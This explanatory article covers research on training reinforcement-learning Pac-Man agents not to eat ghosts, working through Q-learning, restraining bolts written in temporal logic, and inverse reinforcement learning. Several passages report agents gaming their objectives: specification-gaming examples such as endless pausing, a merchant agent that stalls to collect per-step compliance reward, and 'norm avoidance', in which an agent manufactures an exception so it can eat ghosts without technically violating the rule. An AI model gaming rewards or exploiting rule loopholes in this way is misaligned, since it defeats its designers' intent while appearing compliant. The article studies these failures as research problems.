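# Teaching a reinforcement-learning agent to forgo an action the game allows: ghost-eating in Pac-Man

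## The Pac-Man problem and the basics of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent acts without being shown the right move, receives a number as its reward, and over many thousands of attempts shifts toward actions that have brought higher rewards. Games suit this method because their scores can serve as the reward.

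A game's score can reward behaviour that the agent's designer does not want. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player steers a yellow disc through a maze, eating dots while ghosts give chase. At times the player can also eat the ghosts for points. Suppose the designer wants an agent that wins without eating ghosts. An agent that learns from the score alone will eat them. Since 2018, researchers have used this small problem to study how to get an agent to forgo an action that the rules permit and the main reward (the reward from the task itself) encourages.

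### Permitted, rewarded and unwanted

Eating a ghost is easy to confuse with an illegal move, a bug or an accident, each of which needs a different remedy.

An agent needs no training to avoid illegal moves. DeNero and Klein's *pacman.py*, the program used in most of this research, lists the legal moves based on Pac-Man's position and the walls, and stops with an error if the agent submits any other move. Pac-Man therefore cannot walk through a wall, however much reward lies behind it. But when Pac-Man touches an edible ghost, the program raises no error and adds 200 points.

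Bugs are closer to the mark. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, reproduce a list of exploits that researchers at DeepMind collected under the name "specification gaming". An agent in a boat race goes round in circles hitting the same reward targets and never races. Another agent pauses its game forever so as not to lose. A sorting program returns an empty list, which the evaluation metric counts as sorted. In all of these the reward fails to capture what its author meant, and a better-written reward would cure the fault. The author of Pac-Man did mean ghosts to be worth points, so an agent that eats them is simply playing well. The objection comes from outside the game. (Some researchers use "specification gaming" more loosely, for any way of reaching a goal that the affected community finds unacceptable, and on that usage ghost-eating would count.)

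Rossi and Mattei also give two cases with the same structure as ghost-eating, in which a system that is working properly may recommend something people don't want it to. A parent may not want a film service to recommend certain films to a child, even though the child would watch them and the service would collect a high reward. A doctor may not want a decision-support system to suggest a drug that usually works, because of how it affects the patient's quality of life.

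Accidental ghost-eating is hard to separate from deliberate ghost-eating because the game has no "eat" command. Pac-Man can only move north, south, east or west, or stop, and it eats an edible ghost when the two come close enough together, which can happen through the ghost's own move. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which Pac-Man eats a ghost in the same step as the pellet that makes ghosts edible, so the ghost was not yet edible when the agent chose its move.

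The same paper compares two trained agents. The "safe" agent could not distinguish edible ghosts from dangerous ones and learned to avoid both. Over 100 games, it ate an average of 0.05 ghosts per game. The "hungry" agent, which could tell them apart, ate 1.70. The safe agent's figure gives a rough idea of how often an agent eats a ghost through bad luck alone, and most of the difference between the two figures is due to learned behaviour. Each ghost eaten counts as one violation, whether by luck or by choice, and a compliant policy commits no violations, or as few as the environment allows.

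### From a Berkeley classroom to "vegan" Pac-Man

The Pac-Man example came from IBM. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) wanted to show that an agent could learn an unstated constraint from demonstrations, and they needed a task in which the constraint conflicts with the score. They chose not eating ghosts as the constraint, since the best play in the ordinary game is to eat them. Their agent learned to eat almost none. Later papers usually cite the shorter version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019).

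The nickname appeared within weeks in a Fudzilla news item, *IBM turns Pac Man vegan* (2018). Neufeld and colleagues adopted it in 2021 and added a "vegetarian" version, in which the agent may eat ghosts of only one colour. That version forbade eating blue ghosts, whereas *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) allows the agent to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one.

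A reader commenting on harrymcc's Slashdot post *IBM Researchers Teach Pac-Man To Do No Harm* (2018) objected that an agent too simple to notice what the special pellets do would behave in just the same way. The objection is partly right, since the "safe" agent is more or less that agent. But such an agent cannot follow a more selective rule, such as sparing the blue ghost and eating the orange one, because it has never learned that either is edible.

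Researchers kept using Pac-Man partly because it was already available. DeNero and Klein built their version for the introductory AI course at the University of California, Berkeley, where students already programmed reinforcement-learning agents for it. In *Teaching Introductory Artificial Intelligence with Pac-Man*, DeNero and Klein (2010) explain that they wanted a setting that was intuitive but still contained hard problems, and students can map objects moving on a grid onto the formal definitions. Neufeld and colleagues liked the closed environment, whose mechanics a researcher can isolate and vary. By 2026, half a dozen papers had used the game to test whether agents obey norms, though Neufeld and colleagues conceded in 2021 that it offers few opportunities to work with norms of real ethical meaning. The game tests whether a method can suppress a rewarded behaviour, and the ghosts stand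 in for whatever a designer might want to protect.

### Rules and scores

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a pellet | +10 |
| Eating the last pellet, which wins the game | +500 more |
| Touching a normal ghost, which loses the game | −500 |
| Each step | −1 |
| Eating a power pellet | 0 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 |

When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, every ghost turns "scared" for 40 frames, which in the Berkeley program means 40 moves. Scared ghosts move at half speed and can't harm Pac-Man. If Pac-Man eats one, it returns to its starting place and is immediately dangerous again. The arcade original awarded 50 points for a power pellet and doubled the value of each successive ghost, whereas the Berkeley version awards a flat 200 per ghost and nothing for the power pellet. Winning depends only on the ordinary pellets, so the agent doesn't have to scare or eat any ghosts.

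The 2018 maze is a grid of 20 by 11 cells with 97 pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. Each ghost can go down at most twice, once per power pellet, and a win takes at least 100 steps. The ceiling on the score is therefore

97 × 10 + 500 + 2 × 2 × 200 − 100 = 2,170.

An agent that eats no ghosts loses the 800 points in the third term, which lowers the upper bound on its score to 1,370. By the same arithmetic, a vegetarian agent can reach at most 1,770. The real maximum is a little lower in each case because a win takes more than 100 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues recorded a best game of 2,144 and an average of about 1,676 over 100 games for an agent trained purely on the score.

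So the designer is asking the agent to give up about 37% of the highest possible score. On points alone, nearly any ghost that Pac-Man can catch is worth the detour. Ghosts stay scared for only 40 moves, so the time spent on a chase takes at most 40 points off the score, while eating the ghost adds 200.

The maze matters when comparing results across papers. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use a smaller maze of 5 by 18 cells, with 55 pellets and a maximum score of 1,795. With two ghosts and two power pellets, eating ghosts can earn 800 of those points (45%), so a vegan agent can score at most 995. A score of 900 would be very good in this maze but poor in the larger one. Violation counts are also hard to compare across mazes, because ghosts are easier to avoid where there is more room.

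### States, actions and returns

Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, a formal model with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each such move, and a discount factor.

A state is everything in the present that affects what happens next. In Pac-Man, it includes the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, the remaining pellets, and how long each ghost will stay scared. The actions are moving in one of the four directions and stopping. The transition probabilities cover what the agent does not control, mainly the ghosts, which move at random in the research versions. For example, going east determines Pac-Man's next position but not the ghosts' positions.

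A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Go toward the nearest pellet unless a normal ghost is within two cells" is a policy, though learned policies are usually too complex to state in a sentence. A policy can also be random. For example, in some state the agent might go east 70% of the time and north otherwise.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

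G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present move, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With γ = 0.9, a ghost that Pac-Man will eat ten moves from now adds about 70 points to the present return, and a win 100 moves away adds practically nothing. With γ = 0.99, the ghost adds 181 points and the win adds 183. An agent with a low γ may therefore chase a nearby ghost and give almost no weight to the end of the game.

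A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Suppose a scared ghost stands just east of Pac-Man and a pellet lies to the west. Q(s, East) includes the reward for eating the ghost and any rewards expected afterward, and Q(s, West) does the same for the pellet. An agent with accurate Q-values needs no further planning because it can simply choose whichever of the five actions has the highest Q-value in its current state.

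### One Q-learning update

The agent does not begin with accurate Q-values, and Q-learning is a way of getting them from experience. Royal Holloway, the University of London college, traces the method to Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. Its attraction was that the agent could learn to act well without first building a model of how the environment behaves. After each move the agent corrects one estimate:

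Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The term with "max" is the highest Q-value among the actions available in s′. Together with r, it forms the target, a new estimate of what the move was worth. The bracket contains the error, which is the difference between the target and the old estimate. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update.

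Take the state with the ghost to the east, early in training. The numbers are invented, but the game's own points go into them. Let Q(s, East) be 50 and Q(s, West) be 60, so that the agent prefers the pellet. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1. On this occasion the agent tries East anyway and eats the ghost. The reward is 200 minus 1 for the step, or 199. If the best Q-value in the new state is 60, the target is 199 + 0.9 × 60 = 253. The old estimate was 203 too low, and the agent corrects a tenth of that:

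Q(s, East) ← 50 + 0.1 × 203 = 70.3

Eating one ghost has raised the estimated value of East above that of West, so the agent's preference has reversed. Eating more ghosts would move the estimate closer to 253. If the ghost had been worth nothing, the target would have been 53 and the new estimate 50.3, and the agent would still prefer the pellet.

The update also affects the values of earlier moves. The best Q-value in state s has risen from 60 to 70.3, so when the agent next updates the move that led into s, the target for that move is about 9 points higher. Over many games, the increase spreads back along the corridor to the power pellet, and the agent learns to seek out the pellet even though eating it scores no points.

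The agent sometimes tries East even when West looks better because during training it usually follows a rule called ε-greedy, which plays a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise plays the action with the highest Q-value. Some exploration of this kind is essential. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 so long as the agent keeps sampling every action in every state and stores the values separately. For the designer of a vegan agent, better learning makes the problem worse, because under these conditions the agent eats ghosts over and over in training and converges to the best policy for the main reward, which includes eating ghosts.

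Storing each Q-value separately is not practical here. The 97 pellets, each either present or gone, can form about 10²⁹ patterns, even before counting the positions of the ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore computed each Q-value as a weighted sum of a few features, including the distance to the next pellet and whether a collision with a scared ghost is possible. The update then changes the weights. If the collision feature has the value 1 in the example above, its weight rises by 20.3. This raises the estimated value of every state in which such a collision is possible, so the agent does not have to learn about ghosts separately in each corridor.

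### Neural networks and policy gradients

A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The network takes the state as input, either as a list of features or as the raw screen image, and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent also stores many recent moves and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive moves are too similar to make good training data. The logic of the update stays the same, but the convergence proof does not cover DQNs because it assumes that each Q-value is stored separately.

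In policy-gradient methods, the network outputs the policy itself, a probability for each action, rather than Q-values. Training adjusts these probabilities directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent's average prospects in that state. Researchers call this difference the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method of this kind, discourages large changes in a single round by removing any gain from pushing the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band. Suppose the agent goes east beside a scared ghost with probability 0.25, eats the ghost, and finds a large advantage. With a band of 20% either way, training gains nothing in that round from raising the probability above 0.30, though the habit still forms over several rounds. A PPO agent that draws its moves from these probabilities may still eat an occasional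 ghost long after the action has become unlikely, while an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value stops in a given state as soon as another action overtakes it.

DQN and PPO agents learn from the same score, so the choice of method has relatively little effect on how many ghosts they eat. With no norm in force, the DQN and PPO agents of Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler each ate more than 3.6 of the four available ghosts per game.

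### Where a designer can intervene

A designer can change the reward, the set of available actions, or the trained policy. All three have a place in the worked example.

The designer can change the reward, r, by removing the 200 points for eating a ghost, or by subtracting a penalty as well, so that the target for East drops until the agent prefers West again. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a variant in which the designer mixes demonstrations of high-scoring play with demonstrations of restraint and then infers a reward from the mixture. This also produces a new reward, but takes more steps. Either way, the agent must train on the new reward, and Neufeld and colleagues point out that even a small change to the rule then means training again from scratch.

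Changing the set of actions means removing East from the list whenever a scared ghost is there. The agent then picks West, which it estimates at 60, even though it estimates East at 70.3. This requires no retraining, but because East still has the higher estimate, the agent will eat the ghost if the component that removes East ever fails to detect a scared ghost there.

The remaining option is to directly alter the policy of an agent that has already learned to hunt ghosts, by further training or by editing, until it turns west on its own. This is the natural choice for a designer who discovers the unwanted behaviour late and wants to keep what the agent has learned about mazes, pellets and staying alive.

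## Defining what the agent must not do

A program, unlike a person, needs more than the instruction not to eat ghosts, because none of Pac-Man's five actions is "eat". Before a designer can punish, limit or block ghost-eating, someone has to define which combinations of positions, ghosts and moves count as eating a ghost, precisely enough for a program to check at every step.

### Eating as an event

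For their 2021 "vegan" agent, Neufeld and colleagues split eating a ghost into two conditions: the ghost is scared, and Pac-Man and the ghost move into the same cell. Because Pac-Man has to choose its move before it knows where the ghost will go, they took a "cautious" view, in which a move counts as eating if it could reasonably lead to eating. Going north counts whenever a scared ghost is within one cell of where Pac-Man would land. With Pac-Man at (2, 3), a scared ghost at (2, 5), (1, 4) or (3, 4) is enough to rule out North.

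*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the general form of such definitions as "in a given context, X counts as Y." Suppose a rule forbids violating patient privacy, and someone opens a particular file. A program can't identify a violation from the rule and the action alone. It also needs a rule that opening that file counts as violating patient privacy. "North counts as eating" is a rule of the same kind, with the positions of the ghosts as its context.

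The cautious definition forbids some harmless moves, since the ghost at (2, 5) may well move away. That is reasonable if the designer wants to block moves in advance. A designer who punishes the agent afterwards can use the actual eating of a ghost, which is easy to detect in Pac-Man because the score jumps by 200.

The two definitions give different results when Pac-Man eats a power pellet and a ghost in the same step. Eating the ghost is a violation under one definition, but the cautious definition allows the move because the ghost is not yet scared. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to doing something unethical without being able to recognise that it is unethical. The comparison is a little generous, because the definition left out a case that could be predicted. The positions of the pellet and the ghost are both known before the move, and the pellet always has the same effect.

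To fix this, they went through the records of past violations, found four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and added a rule against entering those places with a ghost nearby. A more direct fix would be to count a move as eating if it lands on a power pellet while any ghost, scared or not, is within one cell. Some designers may prefer to allow this case, because without the pellet the same collision would have lost the game, and eating the ghost there looks more like self-defence than hunting.

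Sometimes every move is forbidden, for example when Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. Neufeld calls this a normative deadlock. A definition that only sorts moves into compliant and non-compliant gives no guidance here, so Neufeld's 2024 method instead counts violations, which lets the agent choose the move that breaks the fewest rules.

### Labels and their errors

A labelling function recognises these events. After each step, it returns the named facts that hold, such as "eatBlue", "eatOrange" or "score100". Neufeld and colleagues label the new state in their 2026 paper, while *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) labels the state together with the action. The choice matters for ghost-eating because an eaten ghost goes straight back to its starting place, so the positions on the board afterwards don't show that Pac-Man ate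 it. A function that labels only the new state therefore depends on the program recording that the ghost was eaten.

In Pac-Man the program knows everything and can supply perfect labels. A robot with a camera can't, and even a very good detector does badly on rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a case in which an agent moves around an office of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent has found coffee is

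(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of the alarms are false, because there are so many more cells without coffee in which the sensor can go wrong.

The problem gets worse as training makes the event rarer. If the agent eats a ghost once in every 100 moves, half of the alarms from the same 99% detector are genuine. Once the agent has improved to one ghost in 20,000 moves, only about one alarm in 200 is genuine, and nearly all the punishment the agent receives is for moves on which it ate no ghost.

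Random false alarms do limited damage to the prohibition, since the agent is still punished far more often when it eats a ghost than when it doesn't. But they lower the average reward for every move. If each alarm deducts 1,000 points, false alarms on 1% of moves deduct an average of 10 points per move, which is as much as a pellet is worth. Missed events weaken the prohibition directly. If the penalty is 300 points and the detector catches 60% of the ghosts eaten, the average penalty is 180 points, so the agent still gains an average of 20 points by eating a ghost worth 200.

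Consistent errors are worse than random ones because the agent can learn to exploit them. If the detector always misses the orange ghost, the agent will learn that eating orange ghosts brings no penalty. The colours are hard to tell apart on screen because scared ghosts turn very pale. In the 2026 experiments, DQN agents that learned from screen images ate the forbidden ghost about 0.10 times per game in the vegetarian version, against 0.05 for agents that received a list of features. The labels were correct in both cases, but the agents using images could not see the difference well. A detector working from the same images would have the same trouble.

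When a label is uncertain, a designer can pick a cut-off probability and treat any event above it as having happened. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested this method in a small grid world where the agent digs for gold. It also tested a method that keeps a running probability but treats each label's error as independent. Both methods worked with perfect labels, but each was sensitive to labelling errors in at least one case. Parac and colleagues also keep probabilities rather than yes-or-no labels, and their agents did about as well as agents given hand-written task descriptions.

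### Writing rules as violation conditions

Labels describe single steps, but many rules concern what happens over time. Researchers write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic. The two needed here are "eventually", written ♢, and "until", written U. The version for games and other tasks that end is called LTLf (f for "finite").

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) used this logic to restrain a learning agent, naming their method after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. An authority writes the rules using its own description of the world, which may have nothing in common with the features the agent learns from. In Pac-Man, the authority only needs to know when Pac-Man eats a ghost, and the agent can keep learning from distances and pellets.

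A program then converts each formula into an automaton, a machine with a handful of states that moves between them as labels arrive. The agent receives the automaton's current state as input along with the state of the game, so it can use ordinary Q-learning or PPO even for rules that depend on the past. When the automaton reaches a state that marks the formula as satisfied, the authority adds a reward or, in later versions, a punishment. However, every added rule multiplies the number of possible states.

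The vegan rule is the simplest of those that Neufeld and colleagues tried in 2026. Its violation condition is

♢(eatBlue ∨ eatOrange),

or "eventually, Pac-Man eats a blue ghost or an orange one". The automaton has two states, one for before any ghost-eating and one for after. Left alone, it would stay in the second state for the rest of the game, and the agent would have no reason to spare the next ghost. The program therefore resets the automaton after each violation. With the reset, the automaton has nothing to remember between steps, and the rule amounts to a fixed penalty for each ghost.

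*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) defines the vegetarian version by keeping the vegan rule and adding a permission to eat the blue ghost. A permission has its own condition, here ♢eatBlue, and adds back exactly what the general rule subtracts. If the penalty is 1,000, the rule subtracts 1,000 when Pac-Man eats the blue ghost and the permission adds 1,000 back, so he keeps the 200 points from the game. This lets the designer add an exception without rewriting the rule. Taken literally, however, if Pac-Man eats both ghosts in one move, the vegan condition is met only once, the permission cancels the penalty, and he isn't penalized for eating the orange ghost. Forbidding him directly from eating orange ghosts would avoid this.

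The third rule has a deadline: starting from a score of 0, Pac-Man must eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. Neufeld and colleagues call this rule "hungry", and it is violated under the condition

♢(score0 ∧ (¬eat U score100)),

where "eat" stands for eating either ghost and ¬ means "not". Here the automaton does have something to remember, namely whether the duty is still open. The order of events within a step matters too. A ghost is worth 200 points, so eating one normally takes the score past 100 in the same step, and the formula as written would treat that as too late. The labelling function has to register the ghost before it registers the score. Deadlines are also harder to learn, because the punishment arrives long after the moves that caused it. When Neufeld and colleagues trained agents from screen images on "hungry" and the vegan rule together, the agents failed to learn to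 play well.

The last rule applies only after a violation. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must stop for one turn. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. Such obligations are a problem for any method that combines all the rules into one formula. "Never eat a ghost, and whenever you eat a ghost, stop" is true in exactly the same games as "never eat a ghost", so the second half adds nothing, and an agent that has already eaten a ghost has no reason to stop. Separate violation conditions solve this, because the agent is penalized once for eating the ghost and again for failing to stop. Neufeld and colleagues tested this by combining the rule with the vegan rule and "hungry", which makes eating one ghost hard to avoid. The PPO agents ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and almost always stopped afterwards, with 0.003 failures per game.

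Someone still has to write the formulas. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts* recommends temporal logic to avoid the human error in writing reward functions by hand, while *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) warns that translating rules into temporal logic by hand also introduces human error. Both are right. The cases of the two ghosts in one move and the late "hungry" meal show how easily a formula can differ slightly from what its author meant, though a formula is at least short enough for another person to read and check.

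### Rewarding abstention or punishing violations

The original restraining bolt rewarded the agent for satisfying a rule. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that this can backfire when a rule applies only in certain situations. For example, an agent satisfies a rule against taking wood from trees at every step in which it is nowhere near a tree. It therefore collects the reward just for letting time pass, and in their experiments the agent got stuck in cycles to collect more.

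They explain the problem with a small example. A merchant begins in a dangerous area, under attack by bandits. Further on are a rock, a tree and a market. Extracting ore or wood earns 50 points, and each item unloaded at the market earns 100. The rule forbids taking wood, and the merchant receives a reward r for every step in which it keeps to the rule. It has three plans to choose from. It can obey, selling only the ore. It can take the wood as well. Or it can stall, staying among the bandits and making futile attempts to escape until it reaches the damage limit after 15 attempts and loses 50 points. With discount factor γ, the plans are worth:

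- Obey: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)
- Take the wood: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴
- Stall: r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Obeying beats taking the wood only if r is greater than 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.14 when γ is 0.9. But stalling lasts five steps longer than obeying and collects r in each of them, so obeying beats stalling only if r is less than 59.99. No value of r satisfies both conditions. Putting numbers into the formulas shows what the merchant does instead:

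| Reward per compliant step | Obey | Take the wood | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 434 | **465** | 426 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | **625** |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | **863** |

When r is below about 74, the merchant breaks the rule, and when r is higher, it stalls. A range of r might work with a different discount factor, but according to the paper, the designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the main task.

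They solved this by punishing violations rather than rewarding compliance, in what they call a normative restraining bolt. If the merchant receives a penalty p for taking wood and nothing for compliance, obeying is worth 75.4, stalling is worth −10.3, and taking the wood is worth 143.0 − 0.656p. Obeying is the best plan for any p above 103.14, and there is no upper limit because the merchant no longer earns a reward for time spent not breaking the rule.

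Pac-Man would have the same problem. A reward for each step without eating a ghost would have to exceed 200 to make the agent give up a 200-point ghost. But when one pellet is left and the agent can avoid the ghosts, with γ at 0.9, any reward above about 58 per step gives a higher return for wandering forever than for eating the pellet and winning. Rewarding the agent only when it passes up a scared ghost within reach would not help much either, since the agent would then have a reason to eat power pellets and stay near scared ghosts.

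In a test of the punishing version on a larger map, one set of rules forbade the merchant to enter dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5, and required it to hand over its goods if attacked there, with a penalty of 120 for refusing. The merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area, so it went in and gave up its goods, then went round the second. Without the reset, according to the paper, it would have entered the second area too, since it would have been punished either way. In another test, the rules banned taking wood except when the merchant had none, and the merchant took wood exactly once.

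Punishment also has a drawback because designers had to find the size of each penalty by trial and error, as AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) notes.

### Norm avoidance

An agent can also escape punishment by creating circumstances in which the rule does not apply. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues call this norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and Alcaraz discusses it at length in a doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). People do it too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose around the world, partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

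Alcaraz's Pac-Man example is a vegan rule with one exception: Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost that is next to it, to protect itself. Since ghosts are worth points, the agent does best by walking up to orange ghosts and then "defending" itself. It never commits a violation, and it eats ghosts that the rule was there to save. (In the Berkeley game a scared ghost is harmless, so nobody would need this particular exception.)

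The thesis calls a norm "defeated" when an exception switches it off. Doing what a defeated norm forbids is not a violation, but it is norm avoidance unless the agent has a good excuse. Alcaraz accepts two excuses. The first is that something outside the agent's control defeated the norm and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The second is that the agent defeated the norm while properly pursuing another goal that it could not have reached otherwise. The formal definition, read literally, requires both excuses at once, but the explanation and the test cases treat either as enough.

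Alcaraz built six small test environments by varying who defeats the norm, whether there is another compliant route, and whether the agent has a second goal:

- A self-driving car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is blocked, and there is no other way, so the car should use the pavement.
- The road is blocked again, but there is a longer way round. The car should take it.
- An energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has consumed less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. It could deliberately consume less in order to qualify, and it should not.
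- The same system consumes less because it is sharing energy with neighbours, which is a goal in its own right. It may then buy.
- A tram may speed only when it is late. It could wait for extra passengers and then speed to catch up, but it should leave on time.
- The tram is at a very busy stop, where serving the extra passengers is a second goal. It may wait, but should then shorten its next stop rather than speed.

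An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in just the first case. Alcaraz's remedies give the agent several sets of Q-values and rank them lexicographically, so that a lower goal only decides between options that are equally good for the higher one. The simplest remedy, Lex, first minimises violations, then minimises breaches of norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward. An agent counts as responsible for defeating a norm if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. Lex got four cases right, but it drove on the pavement when there was a way round, because the agent had not caused the blockage, and it failed to buy energy after sharing.

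Lex-C adds two goals above the reward: reaching the designer's objectives, and complying even with norms that something else has defeated. It took the detour and got five of the six cases right. Lex-O also excuses an agent that defeated a norm on a legitimate route to another objective, and it got all six right. Unlike Lex, both need the designer to mark which states achieve an objective.

These results show little more than that the remedies satisfy the definition. Each environment has only a handful of states and no randomness, and Alcaraz derived the cases from the same considerations as the definition. Nobody has yet shown that Lex-O would stop a Pac-Man agent from seeking out orange ghosts in a game where ghosts move at random and responsibility is probabilistic. Alcaraz also points out that two agents could cooperate by each defeating the norms that restrain the other.

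Something close to norm avoidance may already have happened in Pac-Man. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues trained DQN agents on "hungry" and the vegan rule together. The agents missed the deadline in 41% of games and ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game. In at least half of the games, then, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, so its score can't have reached 100. The agents won 18% of their games, with an average score of 44. It is unclear from these figures whether they had learned to keep the score down or just died early. Either way, these games count as free of violations, even though Pac-Man didn't do what the "hungry" rule was meant to make it do.

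If a vegan agent never eats power pellets, the ghosts never become edible and the rule has nothing to forbid. This is not norm avoidance in Alcaraz's sense, because the agent uses no exception and the ghosts go uneaten, which is the purpose of the rule. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately did something similar in 2021 when they steered Pac-Man away from places where it might be unable to comply. Avoiding such situations is usually acceptable under a prohibition, but not under a duty to do something. For example, an agent that never reaches 100 points has not fed itself, and a robot that must help injured people should not learn to look away from them.

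There are still practical reasons to want a vegan agent that eats power pellets. An agent that avoids them gives up 40 moves of safety per pellet and gets little practice at sparing a ghost it could catch. If a later game starts with the ghosts already scared, such an agent may well eat them. A designer worried about this can start some training games that way.

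## Learning the prohibition from examples

A designer may be able to show acceptable play without being able to write down the rule behind it. Someone who doesn't know temporal logic can still play a hundred games of Pac-Man without eating any ghosts. The agent then has to infer what the player was avoiding from recordings of those games. Copying the player's moves would not be enough, because the agent will soon reach positions the player never faced.

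### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy, or recordings of one, and looks for a reward that the policy would maximise, which reverses the ordinary task of finding a policy for a given reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The IBM team that introduced the vegan Pac-Man problem used a later version from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004).

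The designer first picks some features, meaning quantities that the reward might depend on. The IBM team chose four: the pellets eaten in a step, whether Pac-Man won, the ghosts eaten, and whether Pac-Man lost. The unknown reward is then a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × pellets + w₂ × win + w₃ × ghosts + w₄ × loss

Next, the program works out the player's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature over a game. If φₜ is the list of feature values at step t, the feature expectations of a policy π are

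μ(π) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The program estimates the player's feature expectations by averaging over the recordings, and any other policy's by letting that policy play and counting. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's expected return is w · μ(π), the sum of each feature expectation times its weight. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return under any weights. This is why Abbeel and Ng could guarantee that their agent performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's true weights, even if the program never finds those weights.

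The program finds weights by repeatedly comparing the player with trained agents. In a hypothetical example, the player averages 95 pellets, 0.9 wins, no ghosts and 0.1 losses per game, and the first agent matches this except that it eats three ghosts. The player can only have done better than this agent if ghosts have a negative weight. The program picks the weights that put the player ahead by the widest margin, trains a new agent on them, and counts again. If the new agent avoids ghosts so much that it wins only half its games, the next set must give winning a larger weight. The program stops when no weights put the player clearly ahead of every agent so far. The designer then chooses among several sets of weights by looking at how the resulting agents play.

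### A hundred vegan games

Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred recordings of people playing, but they used games played by a trained agent instead. They trained it on the game score with 1,000 points deducted for every ghost eaten, so eating one meant a net loss of 800 points. To imitate human error, they gave each move a 3% chance of being random. They recorded 100 of these games and ran inverse reinforcement learning on them. As a check, they also ran it on 100 games by an agent trained only on the score, to see whether it would recover the game's own reward.

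Only the ratios between weights affect behaviour, so the recovered weights below are on the scale of the game's own reward, with absolute values that add up to 1,210.

| Feature | Game's reward | Recovered from score-seeking play | Demonstrator's reward | Recovered from vegan play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet | 10 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Win | 500 | 122 | 500 | 53 |
| Ghost eaten | 200 | 249 | −800 | −930 |
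| Loss | −500 | −837 | −500 | −225 |

The learned weights all have the right signs, but their sizes are well off. In the check, the weights made eating a ghost worth twice as much as a win, while the game rewards a win two and a half times as much as eating a ghost. Noothigattu and colleagues still counted the check as a success because both sets of weights lead to almost the same best play, which is all the method guarantees.

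The vegan weights penalize losing too little relative to eating a ghost. Under the demonstrator's own reward, losing a game it would otherwise win lowers its total by more than 1,000 points, so it would eat a ghost if that saved the game. Under the recovered weights, losing lowers the total by at most about 540 points, even on the first move, so an agent trained on them would lose the game to spare one ghost. (Both figures ignore discounting.) This choice hardly ever comes up in Pac-Man, because the ghosts are usually all scared or all dangerous, so the recordings contained little evidence about which outcome was worse for the demonstrator.

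An agent trained on the recovered weights alone averaged 1,268.52 points over 100 games and ate three ghosts in total. Its average was 93% of the 1,370 points that an agent can score at most without eating ghosts. The agent trained only on the score averaged 1,675.86, so abstaining lowered the average score by about 407 points per game, roughly the value of two ghosts.

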